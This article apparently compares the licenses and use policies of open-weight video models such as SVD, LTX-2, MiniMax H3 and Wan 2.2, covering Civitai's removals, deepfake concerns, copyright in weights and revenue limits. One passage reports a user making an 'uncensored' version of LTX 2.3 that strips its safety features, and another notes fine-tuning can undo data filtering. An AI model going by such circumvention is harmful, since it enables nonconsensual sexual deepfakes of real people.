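The Apache License 2.0, a common open-source license, grants rights that are "perpetual" and "irrevocable". Developers who use it can release the next version on other terms, but people who already have a copy keep the rights that came with it.

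Before the new policy took effect, Civitai, the model-sharing site that had temporarily banned Stable Diffusion 3 a year earlier, announced that it would remove Stability AI's Core Models from its own generator. It posted the announcement, *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), on July 29, the day before the removal was due. SVD is a Core Model, so the removal would cover it if the generator offered it. Civitai wrote that it had to act to remain compliant and had worked "right up to the deadline" to limit the disruption.

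### Do use rules prevent misuse?

Civitai's response shows that a developer's rules can quickly affect a hosting site, which can't easily hide what it offers. Such rules have much less effect on someone running a model at home.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, offers its H3 video model worldwide through an API but restricts where people may run the weights. Its *Q&A About License* explains that MiniMax can enforce safeguards on its own servers, but that its main concern is "the ability to control compliance after open weights leave our infrastructure". One user replied that nothing stops people in the excluded countries from downloading the model and that only companies will comply.

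Another user in the same discussion had made an "uncensored" version of LTX 2.3, an open-weight video model from the Israeli company Lightricks, and asked about doing the same with H3. Lightricks forbids users to circumvent its models' safety features. The uncensored version may break that rule, but Lightricks had no technical way to prevent it.

Stability AI is in the same position, and since closing its web app and video API, it no longer runs its own filtered service for SVD.

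The most serious worry is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examined 87,000 models and 2 million images on the site and found many deepfakes and a great deal of sexual content. The study is from 2024 and covers images, so it doesn't measure how often people abuse video models. But it shows that some people use weights they can fine-tune to make deepfakes, which SVD could animate.

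Defenders of open weights can point out that people who run a model themselves can study its faults without the developer's permission, and that an artist can animate a client's unpublished work without uploading it. Withdrawing SVD now would also achieve little, because copies are already circulating and newer open-weight models make longer clips with sound.

They can also argue that policing the sites where people share harmful models is more practical. In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the site cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. The ban won't stop a determined person with a private copy, but it makes the tools harder for everyone else to find.

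That example supports regulating hosts more than relying on licenses, since the pressure came from payment companies and lawmakers. A developer can do more before release by removing sexual material from the training data, because every copy of the weights is then affected. Users may still be able to undo this by fine-tuning.

### Can anyone own the weights?

Stability AI's power over private copies also depends on whether copyright protects model weights, which is unsettled. The argument against protection is that US copyright requires a human author, while a training program calculates each weight automatically. But copyright can protect a creative selection of material, and a developer could argue that the weights reflect the choices people make when they design the model, select its data and decide when training has gone well enough.

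The answer matters most for people who never accepted the license. Suppose one user downloads SVD from Stability AI and posts the file on another site without the license, and a stranger downloads it there. Stability AI could sue the first user for breach of contract. The stranger has no contract with Stability AI, so the company would probably need copyright or some other property right to stop the stranger from using the model. It would also need such a right to demand that the other site remove the file, unless that site had accepted the license.

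A developer can rely less on copyright by writing stronger contract terms. Under Lightricks' *LTX-2 Community License Agreement* (2026), a large company that uses the model commercially without paying owes the missed fees plus damages of twice that amount, so $50,000 in missed fees would lead to a $150,000 bill. Lightricks also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", though it is hard to see how it could restrict a copy running offline.

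### Which open-weight video models lead now?

By late 2026 SVD was far behind newer video models. Its clips are silent and last four seconds or less, while MiniMax's open-weight H3 generates up to 15 seconds of video with stereo sound and dialogue in 11 languages. Pinggy's *Best Video Generation AI Models in 2026* (2026), a software company's guide, reports that in October the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked H3 fourth among all models for text-to-video with audio and second without it. No other open-weight model had reached the top tier, although a product derived from H3 ranked second with audio.

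LTX-2.5, which Lightricks released in August 2026, is the other main contender. It can produce 20 seconds of video with sound at up to 4K resolution. Smaller versions run on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory.

The table compares SVD's terms with those of four newer models. KDnuggets' *Top 5 Open Source Video Generation Models* lists Mochi 1, from the American startup Genmo, under the Apache license, and Pinggy lists Alibaba's Wan 2.2 under the same license.

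| Model | Commercial use | Revenue limit | Excluded regions | Rules on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | Free after registering | $1 million a year | None | Users own them but can't train new "foundational" models on them |
| LTX-2 | Free, except in products that compete with Lightricks | $10 million a year | Places under comprehensive sanctions | Users must label them as machine-made; commercial users can't train unrelated models on them |
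| MiniMax H3 | Accounts differ on who needs a license | $20 million a year, according to Pinggy | US, EU, UK and South Korea, without a separate license | Users in excluded regions complain that they need a license even to use outputs |
| Wan 2.2 and Mochi 1 | Free | None | None | None |

A firm earning $5 million a year would need an Enterprise license for SVD but could use LTX-2 or Wan 2.2 for free. SVD has the lowest revenue limit in the table, even though it is by far the oldest model. American and European hobbyists can use SVD without asking permission, which is an advantage over H3.

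With **LTX-2**, Lightricks is more generous than Stability AI about revenue but stricter about competition. A company of any size needs a paid license to use LTX-2 in a product that competes directly with Lightricks' own. Since Lightricks sells video-generation software, that could affect many of the startups most likely to want the model. Lightricks also counts a parent company's revenue if the parent owns at least 50% of the business, while Stability AI counts it only if the parent owns more than 50%. A joint venture split equally between two large studios could therefore exceed the LTX-2 revenue limit while staying under SVD's.

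The LTX-2 license has the same ambiguity about research as the Community License. Organizations with at least $10 million in revenue must get a paid license "in order to use" the model. Read literally, this includes universities with that much revenue. But the penalties in the next sentences apply only to unauthorized commercial use, so Lightricks may not have meant to charge researchers.

The terms for LTX-2.5 are slightly different. On the model's download page, *LTX-2.5*, Lightricks still offers free commercial use but warns that transferring a fine-tune "may require a paid license". That could deter the hobbyists who share fine-tunes, as the terms of Stable Diffusion 3 did in 2024. People must also agree to share their contact details before downloading the weights.

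MiniMax says it excludes the United States from H3's license because of its copyright litigation with major Hollywood studios, and excludes other regions because rules on AI-generated video are changing. It calls the limits temporary and invites people in those places to apply for a license. A user pointed out that the application form required a company name, which a hobbyist doesn't have.

It is also unclear which businesses have to pay. Pinggy reports that companies need written authorization only if their revenue is above $20 million. But *MiniMax commercial licensing*, a help page from Comfy, which sells licenses for H3, tells anyone using the model commercially on their own hardware to buy a license. A small business would be wise to ask MiniMax for a written answer.

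Wan 2.2 and Mochi 1 have the simplest terms because their Apache license meets the Open Source Definition. A business of any size can sell clips made with them or build a competing product. The license alone doesn't make either model open-source AI, because the developer would also have to describe the training data.

Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 and the older CogVideoX-5B have custom licenses, which the video software company Fora Soft says developers should read twice. The European Open Source AI Index reports on its *HunyuanVideo* page that it found no sources for the model's training data, the same gap as in SVD.

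Alibaba has since stopped releasing the weights of its main video models. Wan 2.7 and Wan 3.0 are available only as hosted services. Wan 3.0 was first in the October rankings, and Alibaba charges up to $0.20 per second of video, so it has a clear commercial reason to keep the weights private. However, *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals* (2026) reports that in July the Wan team released the weights of Wan-Dancer-14B, which turns music into dance, under the Apache license.

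Other developers still release general video models under permissive licenses. Pinggy lists MAGI-2 under the Apache license and Kandinsky 6.0 Video, released on October 6, under the MIT license.
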